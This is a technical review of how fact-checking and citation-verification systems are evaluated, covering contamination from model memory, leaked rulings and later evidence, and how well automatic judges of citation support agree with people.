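On FEVEROUS, the models beat random guessing by 12 to 14 points without any evidence. The wording of the claims hardly helped the trained baseline there, so most of this gain probably comes from the models' knowledge. On ClimateFEVER, evidence added only one to three points. Judging by the recall figures, about 72% of its claims carry the same label, so even there the models did better than they would have by always giving that label. Evidence also added little on HOVER, but that may be because the models failed to combine several pieces of it.

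Researchers call a test claim contaminated if a model's training has already given it what it needs to judge the claim. The usual checks look for test questions copied into the training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web, argues that ordinary pretraining can cover the facts a benchmark asks about even if no question was copied, and that these checks can't detect this.

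Ordering claims by date offers some protection, but less as newer models train on later text. Schlichtkrull and colleagues ordered AVeriTeC's claims this way partly so that a model whose training data ended before the test claims began could not have learned the outcomes. The test claims begin at the end of October 2020, and current models have trained on text from years after that. Restricting the evidence to pages older than the claim doesn't help, because the model still has the knowledge it gained in training. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), a report on a competition that imposed this restriction, gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ended in January 2025. Only 22 of the competition's test claims appeared after that date.

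### Hiding the names

If a model remembers an event, the names in the claim probably help. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, therefore tested how hiding the names affected verdicts on 2,554 AVeriTeC claims, 819 supported and 1,735 refuted. Software replaced people, places, dates and other named things with placeholders. The language model Qwen3-14B judged each claim with and without the names, answering "true" or "false" without seeing any evidence.

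| Measure | Original claims | Names hidden | Always "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.405 |
| Recall, supported claims | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Recall, refuted claims | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |

Recall is the share of claims with a given label that the model judged correctly. With the names hidden, the model moved most of the way towards answering "false" every time. It got about 238 fewer supported claims right but about 158 more refuted ones, a net loss of 80 claims out of 2,554, so accuracy fell by only three points.

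It is less clear that hiding names kept the model from using a memory of the outcomes, because it also removes information that any reader would need to check the claim. For example, Qwen gave the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19 a probability of 1.00 of being true, and 0.00 after masking. But the software had mistaken COVID-19 for a person, so the masked claim was that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person, and "false" is a sensible answer to that. Even somebody with a complete newspaper archive couldn't check the masked claim, because they wouldn't know what to look up.

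Lu and Setiawan tried to allow for this with GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, so it can't have memorized later outcomes. They reasoned that if masking hurt Qwen only by making the claims harder, it should hurt GPT-2-XL too. But masking raised GPT-2-XL's recall of supported claims from 0.394 to 0.686. Phi-4, a recent model from a different family, behaved like Qwen, with recall falling from 0.277 to 0.039.

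A model might also shift towards a default answer when a claim is full of placeholders. That should affect true and false claims equally, so Lu and Setiawan compared the two. Masking lowered Qwen's average confidence that a claim was true by 0.279 for true claims and 0.089 for false ones. It raised GPT-2-XL's confidence by almost the same amount for both, 0.087 for true claims and 0.096 for false ones. So the names had helped Qwen distinguish true claims from false ones but had given GPT-2-XL almost no help.

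This rules out the idea that placeholders push every model towards "false". It doesn't show how much of Qwen's loss came from memory of outcomes, which is Lu and Setiawan's explanation, because GPT-2-XL is a poor stand-in for an informed reader. With the names in place, it was right 60.6% of the time, less often than a constant "refuted". If it wasn't using the names, masking them would not make it less accurate. Background knowledge could also explain some of Qwen's loss. Someone who knew about Russia's research institutes but had missed the news of the vaccine would still find the original claim more believable than the masked one. A better control would be a model as capable as Qwen whose training ended before 2020. Another would be to repeat the test with Qwen on claims about events after its training ended. If masking lowered its accuracy just as much there, memory of outcomes could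 not be the main explanation.

The distinction between general knowledge and remembered outcomes matters less for testing whether verifiers use their evidence, since both let a model answer without documents. The probe shows that Qwen and phi-4 have such knowledge and that names help them use it. It doesn't show whether they would still rely on that knowledge with a relevant document in the prompt, because Lu and Setiawan gave them none.

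A more direct test of memory is to hide the fact itself. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) uses claims that software generated from large statistical tables. The researchers removed the number from each claim and asked a language model to fill it in, and it gave the exact value for only about 2% of the claims. They also tested whether the model's knowledge agreed with the claims, counting only the true ones. Agreeing with a true claim is some sign that a model knows the right figure, whereas it can reject a false claim without knowing it. They concluded that almost none of their fact-checking system's performance came from memory. Obscure statistics seem to be much safer test material than events that made the news, though a model that can't produce a number may still recognise it.

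### Articles written from memory

He and colleagues examined the evidence a model remembers as well as its verdicts. They counted a claim as contaminated if the model's own knowledge matched the evidence that human fact-checkers used. They gave the model the claim and asked it to write a fact-checking article without access to any sources. GPT-4o-mini then extracted statements relevant to the claim from both this article and the human fact-checkers' article. It was not allowed to add information or include sentences that only repeated the claim.

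The next step pairs statements from the two articles to maximize their total similarity, using each statement at most once. The contamination score is this total divided by the number of statements in the human article. Suppose the human article yields four statements and the model's article three, and the best pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The score is then 2.3/4, or 0.575.

He and colleagues computed it with three similarity measures. METEOR compares words, and the other two use small language models to compare the meaning of whole statements. For METEOR, they kept the 25% threshold that AVeriTeC uses to decide whether a system has found the right evidence. For the other two, they asked two people trained in journalism or fact-checking to judge 180 claims, then tried every threshold from 0 to 1. Agreement with the human labels was highest at about 0.6, so the invented claim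 above would narrowly avoid being flagged.

They applied this to 901 claims that fact-checkers published between October and December 2025. Depending on the model, between 17.09% and 29.30% of the claims exceeded all three thresholds and were flagged.

| Model | End of training data | Claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.09% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.09% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | unknown | 20.31% |
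| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | 22.97% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | unknown | 29.30% |

The 29.30% comes from a model that may have trained on text from late 2025, as He and colleagues point out. Among the four models whose training data has a known end date, the highest figure is 22.97%.

A model may be able to check a claim made after its training ended if the claim is about an older fact. He and colleagues examined four claims that all six models had apparently been able to check from memory, and three were of this kind. One was that Ronald Reagan signed the law requiring emergency rooms to treat everyone, which he did in 1986. Another was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks to let a walrus sleep. That happened in Scarborough in 2022, and the story was circulating again in December 2025. The third was about free television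 licences in Britain, where the rules had been in place since 2020.

The fourth claim, that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 run for the US Senate, appeared after at least four of the six models had finished training. The models combined his birth year, 2006, with the rule that senators must be at least 30, as the human fact-checkers did. Both facts are old enough for any model to have learned them in training. They don't rule out an announcement, since a person can announce a run for an office he can't hold, but they make the claim very unlikely.

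A human fact-checker is supposed to know how old senators must be, so it would be odd to call it cheating when a model uses the same knowledge. But the claim is a bad test of whether a verifier can find and use evidence, and you can't tell that from its date. Benchmarks that regularly add claims newer than the models' training data also have this problem.

The flags are fairly rough. One meaning-based measure agreed with the human labels on 75.6% of the claims and the other on 82.2%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 97.8%. He and colleagues picked the threshold on the same 180 claims, so agreement on new claims would probably be a little lower. The value of these figures also depends on the share of claims the annotators considered contaminated. If it was a quarter, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with them 75% of the time. Requiring all three measures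 to exceed their thresholds should remove some false alarms, but the agreement figures are for single measures and don't reflect this.

The score also favors long articles, because extra statements can raise it but never lower it. In the example above, a fourth statement with a similarity of only 0.3 to the remaining human statement would raise the score from 0.575 to 0.65, enough for a flag. The method does not check whether the remembered statements are true, and a sentence with the wrong birth year may look much like one with the right year.

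This may be why the number of flagged claims doesn't follow the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o-mini has more flagged claims than GPT-5.2, even though its training data ends almost two years earlier. If the score measured only memory of recent events, GPT-4o-mini should have fewer. Memory clearly plays some part, since all six models scored higher on AVeriTeC's older claims than on the new ones. On one of the meaning-based measures, GPT-5.2 averaged 65.28% on AVeriTeC and 54.12% on the new claims. But much of the remaining similarity may only reflect that both articles are about the same subject. The 17% to 29% is best read as a rough estimate of how many new claims a model could check from what it already knows.

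### Memory in the search query

A model can also use its memory while it is looking for evidence. Some systems ask a language model to write a passage that might answer the claim, and then search for documents that resemble the passage. In theory the passage can be wrong in its details and still lead to the right documents. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, checked how often the passage already contained a statement that follows from the gold evidence. With the search method HyDE and GPT-4o-mini, it did for 83.5% of FEVER claims. The lowest figure for any combination of model, method and dataset was 27.6%, on SciFact.

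A similar method, Query2doc, raised the average share of FEVER's gold evidence found in the top five results from 31% to 36.4%. The share was 40.5% for claims where the model had written down part of the evidence beforehand, and 23.8% for the others. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the method works mainly when the model already knows the answer. That is plausible, but the 31% baseline is an average over all claims, and the claims in the lower-scoring group may be obscure ones that are hard to find evidence for with any method. A match between the model's text and the gold evidence also doesn't necessarily show that the model knew the answer, because a trivial background sentence can follow from that evidence too.

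A verifier may receive good evidence only because the search terms came from the model's memory. Even if the verdict then rests on that evidence, the same system could fail on a claim about something new.

### When the evidence contains the ruling

Large language models don't seem to remember fact-checkers' exact rulings very well. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the website PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. PolitiFact's articles had been online for years, but without any help the standard models reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90 with nine summaries per claim.

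They did this to see whether a database of published fact-checks would make chatbots more reliable, and it clearly does for claims that somebody has already checked. But it changed the models' task to picking out the right summary and copying its verdict. If published fact-checks get into a benchmark that is supposed to test checking, the scores will be far too high.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, explain why this happens so easily. Their main example is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before anyone checked the claim, no reliable source would have had a reason to write that the vaccines would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers had to trace the claim to its basis, the false idea that the vaccines contained squalene, which comes from sharks. The fact-checkers' article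 was then the first web page to refute the claim, and anyone who later searches for evidence is likely to find it.

The shark claim is fairly typical. Glockner and colleagues studied how journalists had refuted 75 false or misleading claims. For 49 of them, the refutation depended on knowing what the claim was based on. Only 20 had evidence that could refute them without this knowledge, which is the kind of evidence an automatic system looks for.

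They therefore required a dataset's evidence to be sufficient for the verdict and to contain no information that only existed after somebody had checked the claim. None of the ten datasets of real-world claims they reviewed met both requirements. Some, such as Liar-Plus, used text from the fact-check itself. Others left that text out, but their evidence often didn't settle the claim.

MultiFC failed on both counts. Its creators had searched Google for the claims and kept the results as evidence. Leaving out the article that a claim came from didn't keep the verdict out of the evidence, because other fact-checkers had often examined the same claim and other websites repeated their findings. For the claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group, the evidence included a Pinterest page that began by attributing the story to fake news.

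Glockner and colleagues searched the evidence for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for telltale phrases, and found leaks for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. They read a sample of 100 of these claims and confirmed leaks for 97. They also read 100 claims that the search had not flagged and found leaks for 32 of them. Together, these figures suggest that the true share was about 77%. Only five of the 100 unflagged claims had evidence against them and no leak.

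### Models that never see the claim

Researchers can look for leaked rulings by training a model on the evidence without the claim, the reverse of the claim-only baseline. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) did this with MultiFC's claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, another fact-checking website. The evidence for each claim was the short text Google showed for the top ten results. On PolitiFact's six labels, BERT got a macro-F1 of 0.282 from the claim alone, 0.359 from the evidence alone and 0.292 from both.

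A model that sees only the evidence, and not the claim, should not be able to predict the verdict if the evidence is ordinary source material. The same encyclopedia page could be used to check both "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat", as Hansen and colleagues point out, and a model that doesn't know which claim it is judging can't get both right. But search results for a particular claim often repeat the claim and may add that it is a hoax.

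BERT's score fell from 0.359 to 0.292 when the claim was added to the evidence, apparently because the model learned to use the claim and neglect the evidence. When Hansen and colleagues took the evidence away from the version that received both, its score hardly changed. Adding the claim did not lower the score of a simpler classifier based on word counts, which did slightly better on PolitiFact with both (0.304) than with the evidence alone (0.299).

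Hansen and colleagues found that the evidence contained clues to the verdict but couldn't identify them. Glockner and colleagues repeated the experiment and scored claims with and without detected leaks separately. Given only the search results, BERT correctly judged 59.2% of the PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence and 23.0% of the rest. Adding the claim raised these figures only slightly, to 59.3% and 25.9%. Since 2,111 of the 2,717 test claims had leaks, the overall score mostly reflected performance on those claims. The two groups of claims might differ in other ways, so Glockner and colleagues also tested the model on the same claims with leaked and with unleaked evidence, and the leaks still made a difference.

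Newer datasets try to keep such pages out. AVeriTeC's annotators could not use the fact-check itself, and their search tool only showed pages from before the claim. Even so, Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had covered the same claim earlier.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) kept the fact-checkers' articles and had GPT-4o-mini remove every sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict. This prevents simple copying, but the remaining text is still leaked evidence by Glockner and colleagues' definition. Someone who knew the verdict selected the facts in it, and for a claim like the one about sharks, those facts include the link that nobody had published before.

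### Evidence from after the claim

Later evidence can help a model even if no fact-checker wrote it. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 but allowed them again in May 2021, because the idea that the virus had come from a laboratory was getting serious attention. A verifier that reads articles from 2021 therefore has a different task from a fact-checker working in April 2020.

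To measure the effect, they removed pages from fact-checking sites from AVeriTeC's evidence, then looked for each remaining answer's publication date in web addresses and the pages' own data. Qwen3-14B, with no training for the task, judged 2,513 claims twice, once using only evidence dated no later than the claim and once using all the evidence. Each time it received the answers most similar to the claim, up to a limit of five. Its accuracy was 0.782 with only the earlier evidence and 0.844 with all the evidence.

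| Claims | Number | Early evidence only | All evidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early evidence found | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 |
| Some early evidence found | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 |
| All claims | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 |

For more than half of the 2,513 claims, the search for dates left no early evidence, so the test compares some evidence with none. Only the other 1,152 claims allow a comparison between earlier and later evidence, and there the gap is 3.1 points, which Lu and Setiawan call strict hindsight. Averaged over all the claims, this group contributes only about 1.4 of the 6.3 points, although their introduction makes the full 3.1 sound like a part of the 6.3.

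Even the 3.1 points are an upper limit, as Lu and Setiawan acknowledge, because the date filter also removes pages whose age nobody could establish. For 40.5% of the answers, the only clue was the date of a copy in the Internet Archive. If the copy is older than the claim, the page must be too. If the copy is newer, the page could be from before or after the claim, and Lu and Setiawan left such pages out. This probably excluded a lot of valid evidence, since AVeriTeC's creators saved a copy of every page they used while building the dataset, so even an old article would have a recent copy. Of all the evidence in the top five, the filter removed 68%, but only 7.7% had a reliable date after the claim.

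The test shows that Qwen does better with more evidence. It does not rule out a small benefit from hindsight, but it does not strongly support the claim that hindsight inflates AVeriTeC scores by six points.

Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on QuanTemp++, a dataset of about 15,000 claims involving numbers, and found a gap of only 0.05 points. The gap is small because V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, had already limited the search to pages from before the claim and removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites. As a result, 91% of the evidence that Qwen received in the unrestricted condition would also have passed the date filter, and for 70% of the claims it received exactly the same evidence in both conditions. Because the conditions were so similar, we can learn little from the result about whether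 Qwen would exploit later evidence if it had any.

A small gap can also mean that a model isn't using the evidence. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal representations of AVeriTeC claims and their evidence. It scored one point lower with all the evidence than with the early evidence alone. They attribute this to the classifier's reliance on what Qwen had already learned. A date test therefore only works on a model that uses its evidence.

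Carefully dating the evidence does not remove the other shortcuts either. V and colleagues trained RoBERTa on QuanTemp++ claims without evidence, and it got 63.2% right, compared with 65.3% with evidence and 57.0% for always choosing the most common label.

### A control for each shortcut

Each shortcut needs its own control, and each control has a weakness.

| Shortcut | Control that isolates it | What can still mislead |
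|---|---|---|
| Wording of the claim | Train a model that has no knowledge of the world, such as a word-counting classifier, on claims and labels alone | A weak model may miss patterns that a better one would find |
| Memory | Ask the language model for verdicts without evidence, with and without the names, and repeat this with an equally capable model whose training ended before the events | Hiding names also removes information that any reader needs, and older models are usually weaker |
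| Leaked ruling | Train a model on the evidence without the claim, then compare scores on the same claims with and without pages that report a fact-check | Other websites repeat rulings in words that a search for known phrases will miss |
| Later evidence | Compare evidence from before the claim with all evidence, using only claims that have some of the former | Many pages have no reliable date, and a model that ignores its evidence will show no gap |

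## How is it checked that a cited source supports the answer?

Evidence can be free of leaks and still not support the answer that cites it. To check whether it does, evaluators split the answer into statements, select those that need a source, pair each one with the passages it cites, and have a judge decide whether the passages support it. The judge can be a person, an entailment model (a small model trained to recognise when one text follows from another), or a general-purpose language model with written instructions.

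Most versions of this procedure draw on a standard from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to the source, ..." with the statement filled in. The reader must first be able to tell what the statement means in its context, including who "he" is and what period it covers. The source doesn't have to be right, so the false statement "Magic Johnson played only for the Giants" is attributable to the fictional passage that Schuster and colleagues wrote.

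### Splitting the answer into statements

A sentence can make several claims, some of which may be impossible to check. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a three-stage method that uses a language model to split sentences into claims. The first stage removes anything that can't be verified. For example, it should remove "iconic" from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". The second stage discards sentences that are ambiguous even in context, which made up at most 5.4% of sentences in the paper's tests. The third stage splits what remains into separate claims and adds missing context in brackets.

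Splitting an answer into separate claims is risky because a claim can lose the context that gave it its meaning. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast on electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulating AI and mark the claim false. A checker can also wrongly mark a claim as supported. "Miller has been described as an architect" could come from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and a page about a Miller who designs buildings would support it. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore check each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all its context restored. If the two verdicts differ, splitting removed important context.

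Splitting a claim into smaller ones has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California exists". How a claim is split also affects the verdict. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small language models check who, what, when, where, why and how separately for each claim, and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on FEVER fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. When they split claims into simple facts instead, accuracy rose to 93.3%, so the fixed list of questions caused the drop, not splitting itself. Checking the parts separately can also approve a claim that matches no single event, because one document supports the person, another the place and a third the date.

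### Citation precision and recall

ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao, Yen and colleagues for answers with citations, turns a judge's rulings on each statement into two scores. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to such support. A citation doesn't count as contributing if it fails to support the sentence alone and the remaining citations would support the sentence without it.

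Here is an invented answer with three sentences and four citations.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson played for the Lakers for 13 seasons. | A (his 13 seasons), B (his birthplace) | yes | A |
| He won five championships and three Most Valuable Player awards. | C (the championships), D (the awards) | yes | C and D |
| He later became part-owner of a baseball team. | none | no | – |

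Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67%. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75%. Passage B doesn't count because A already supports the first sentence without it. C and D both count because the second sentence has full support only from the two together.

A sentence gets no credit for partial support. If passage D mentioned only one award, the second sentence would fail, and recall would drop to 33%. Precision would drop to 25%, because passage C would lose its credit along with D, even though C confirms the championships.

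### How well do the judges agree with people?

People often disagree about whether evidence supports a claim. Zerong and colleagues had two annotators judge 168 pairs of a health claim and a single evidence sentence. With six labels, including partial support and partial refutation, the annotators agreed on 58.3% of the pairs. Merging the partial labels with the full ones raised agreement to 74.4%. For the claim that antibiotics speed up healing, one annotator counted evidence that only 5 out of 100 people benefit as partial support. Claims about what someone said are also difficult to check, because a page can confirm that something is true without showing that a particular politician said it. For these claims, Pavlíček and colleagues use a second model call to check whether the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and its date.

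MiniCheck is a common point of comparison among small automatic checkers. Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced it in 2024 together with LLM-AggreFact, a collection of existing datasets for testing such checkers. Most of the collection is text written by language models, such as summaries and answers to questions, which people have judged for whether a document supports it. The largest MiniCheck model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 14,000 examples from an entailment dataset and 21,000 written by a larger model.

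*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared MiniCheck with general-purpose models on items from LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets. On the LLM-AggreFact items, MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of 82.0%, close to the 85.4% scored by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model given nine worked examples in its instructions. On CoverBench, which includes claims about financial tables and other structured data, MiniCheck scored 59.3% and o1 scored 75.1%. The team then trained ClearCheck, a model similar in size to MiniCheck, on additional examples that combine facts from several documents. ClearCheck scored 66.0% on CoverBench, so better training data closed some of the gap.

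A large model usually checks whether the source supports a long answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A response passes only if the document supports every statement that needs support. A separate check removes evasive responses, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which are easy to support because they say little.

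The judge's instructions made a large difference. When Jacovi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one verdict on the whole response, it accepted 94% of the responses that people had found ungrounded. When they asked it to check each sentence and quote an excerpt supporting it, it accepted only 32%. It also wrongly rejected 17% of grounded responses, up from 1%. Most responses in the test were grounded, so its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.5%, while its macro-F1 rose from 52% to 70%.

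*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judges in the second version of the benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The next table compares these two judges with people. It does the same for judges from two studies of cited answers, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

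| Judge | Source | What it judged | Agreement with people | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Hirsch and colleagues | 50 sentences from research reports | 76% | kappa 0.62 |
| HallOumi, an 8-billion-parameter checker | Agnoli and colleagues | 100 statements from health answers | 81% | kappa 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cheng and colleagues | 320 whole responses | 76% | macro-F1 65% |
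| GPT-5 | Cheng and colleagues | the same 320 responses | 72% | macro-F1 65% |

GPT-5 mini's kappa of 0.62 is not far below the 0.71 between the human annotators in the same study. The FACTS judges look weaker. The rates Cheng and colleagues report imply that 252 of the 320 responses were grounded and 68 were not. Gemini rejected 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses. GPT-5 rejected 46 of them, but also 69 grounded ones. A judge that accepted every response would agree with people 79% of the time, more often than Gemini or GPT-5, although its macro-F1 would be only 44%. A single unsupported detail is enough for a long response to fail, and such details are easy to miss.

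These errors affect the leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the December 2025 grounding scores with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. The published margins of about two points account for chance in which requests were chosen, but not for the judges' mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues also found that models acting as judges scored their own responses about 3% higher on average, which is why the benchmark averages scores over judges from different companies.

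### What audits of cited answers have found

The most recent large audit examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. On 16–18 September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,610 health questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers split the overviews into 24,060 statements and used HallOumi to compare each statement that had citations with the cited pages. They could score 12,175 statements, of which HallOumi classified 47.1% as supported.

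This figure is too low because HallOumi is too strict. In the hand-checked sample of 100 statements, people and HallOumi disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those it was HallOumi that rejected the statement. The published figures imply that people considered 67 of the 100 statements supported. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67, or 76%, and 3 of the other 33, or 9%. If the true share of supported statements is x, it should therefore accept

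0.76x + 0.09(1 − x)

of all statements. Setting this equal to 0.471 gives an x of about 0.57, and Agnoli and colleagues report 56.7%. With error rates based on only 100 statements, this estimate could easily be off by ten points. The rule for unreadable pages may also make it a little too high. If one of a statement's cited pages was unreadable, the statement counted when another page supported it, but dropped out of the calculation when none did.

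A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In the invented answer about Johnson, the uncited sentence about the baseball team lowered recall. If the uncited claims in the overviews are counted the same way, only about 40% of the statements had a citation that supported them. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

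Overviews whose citations supported them better were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria. A statement can match a poor page, or be correct without a matching page. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches, so the results may not apply to short questions. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier study of non-medical searches that found only 11% of claims unsupported by their citations.

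Part of such a difference can come from how each study decides which claims count as supported. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used five labels instead of two. The label "vague" covers claims that the source supports only in broader or less precise terms. A judge with only two labels has to count these claims as either supported or unsupported, and if there are many of them, that choice alone can change the result a lot.

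Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, also cite pages that don't support their claims. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built their own agent and ran it with 14 models. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the cited links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific facts in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. More searching lowered this rate. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

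The scoring probably makes these rates look worse than they are. Onweller and colleagues judged each citation separately, so two pages that support a sentence only in combination would both fail. In the invented answer about Johnson, only passage A would pass, for a score of 25%. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, although the model may have meant it only for the last one. Other evaluations of research agents are more favourable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. These evaluations also tested different systems, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the scoring. The finding that the rates fall with more searching is more convincing,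 because only the search limit changed.

Hirsch and colleagues looked for the point at which support gets lost. In the three open-source research systems they studied, one component searches, another takes notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. They compared what each component wrote with what it had received, and sorted the errors into four types:

- The component wrote something that its input doesn't support.
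- It relied on input that had no citation.
- It relied on cited input but left out the citations.
- It kept only some of the citations that the statement needs.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. Only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation faults. So a statement that its citation doesn't support is not necessarily made up. Often the system's notes contained the support, but the reference was lost before the final report. Components that summarised one document at a time made errors in only 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences.

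Human audits are rarer and usually cover more than citations. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They found problems in 45% of the answers (DW, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*). That figure includes every kind of misrepresentation, so it is not an estimate of how often citations fail.

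### How good are the checkers' own benchmarks?

A checker's score on LLM-AggreFact means little if the items are too easy or the labels are wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied the first problem in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* They had GPT-4o-mini write its reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 items from the nine sources they count in the collection, and kept the roughly 24,100 where the verdict matched the label. After reading 1,000 of these explanations, they defined six kinds of reasoning, such as finding a passage that directly states the claim, combining several passages, and noticing that the document doesn't mention something.

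Direct matching was by far the most common type, but the sources differed a good deal. About half of the items from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, required combining information. In FactCheck-GPT, more than 70% involved noticing that something was absent. Step-by-step checking was rare in every source, reaching about 0.9% at most. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a high score mainly shows that a model can find and match the relevant text.

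They also give an example of an error that such a score can hide. MiniCheck rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C when the document gave the boiling point as 212°F, which is the same temperature.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the method is biased towards it. All the explanations come from GPT-4o-mini and show how it justified its verdicts, which may not be how it reached them or the reasoning the items require. Dropping the 21% of items where it disagreed with the label probably removed many of the harder ones, where matching wasn't enough. The categories are also loose. Their example of step-by-step checking is a recipe instruction whose parts all appear in the document, which looks a lot like direct matching. Written reasoning can also be wrong when the verdict is right. In the boiling-water example, the small model that Rao and Callison-Burch trained on these explanations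 first wrote that 100°C equals 100°F, then that it equals 212°F, and correctly accepted the claim.

To check benchmark labels, Seo and colleagues had four language models judge 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. If at least one model contradicted the label and its reasoning passed three further model-based checks, two of the researchers read the item. Of the 344 items they read, 117 had a wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and in the other 68 the model was wrong. One ambiguous item depended on whether a reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Others depended on rounding, or on a name that the document gives only in part.

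Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking.

| Verifier | Macro-F1 before | Rank | Macro-F1 after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

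The cleaning may have favoured general-purpose models. An item was reviewed only if at least one of four such models had contradicted its label, so mistaken labels that all four agreed with stayed in. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking for this reason, but other large models are likely to make similar judgements. The scores on the ambiguous items fit this suspicion, since o1's macro-F1 there was only 9.4%, when guessing would give around 50%. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases in different ways, which may be true, but they had also chosen these items because a large language model disagreed with the label. MiniCheck's fall from second to fifth is therefore weaker evidence than the wrong labels, which two people confirmed.

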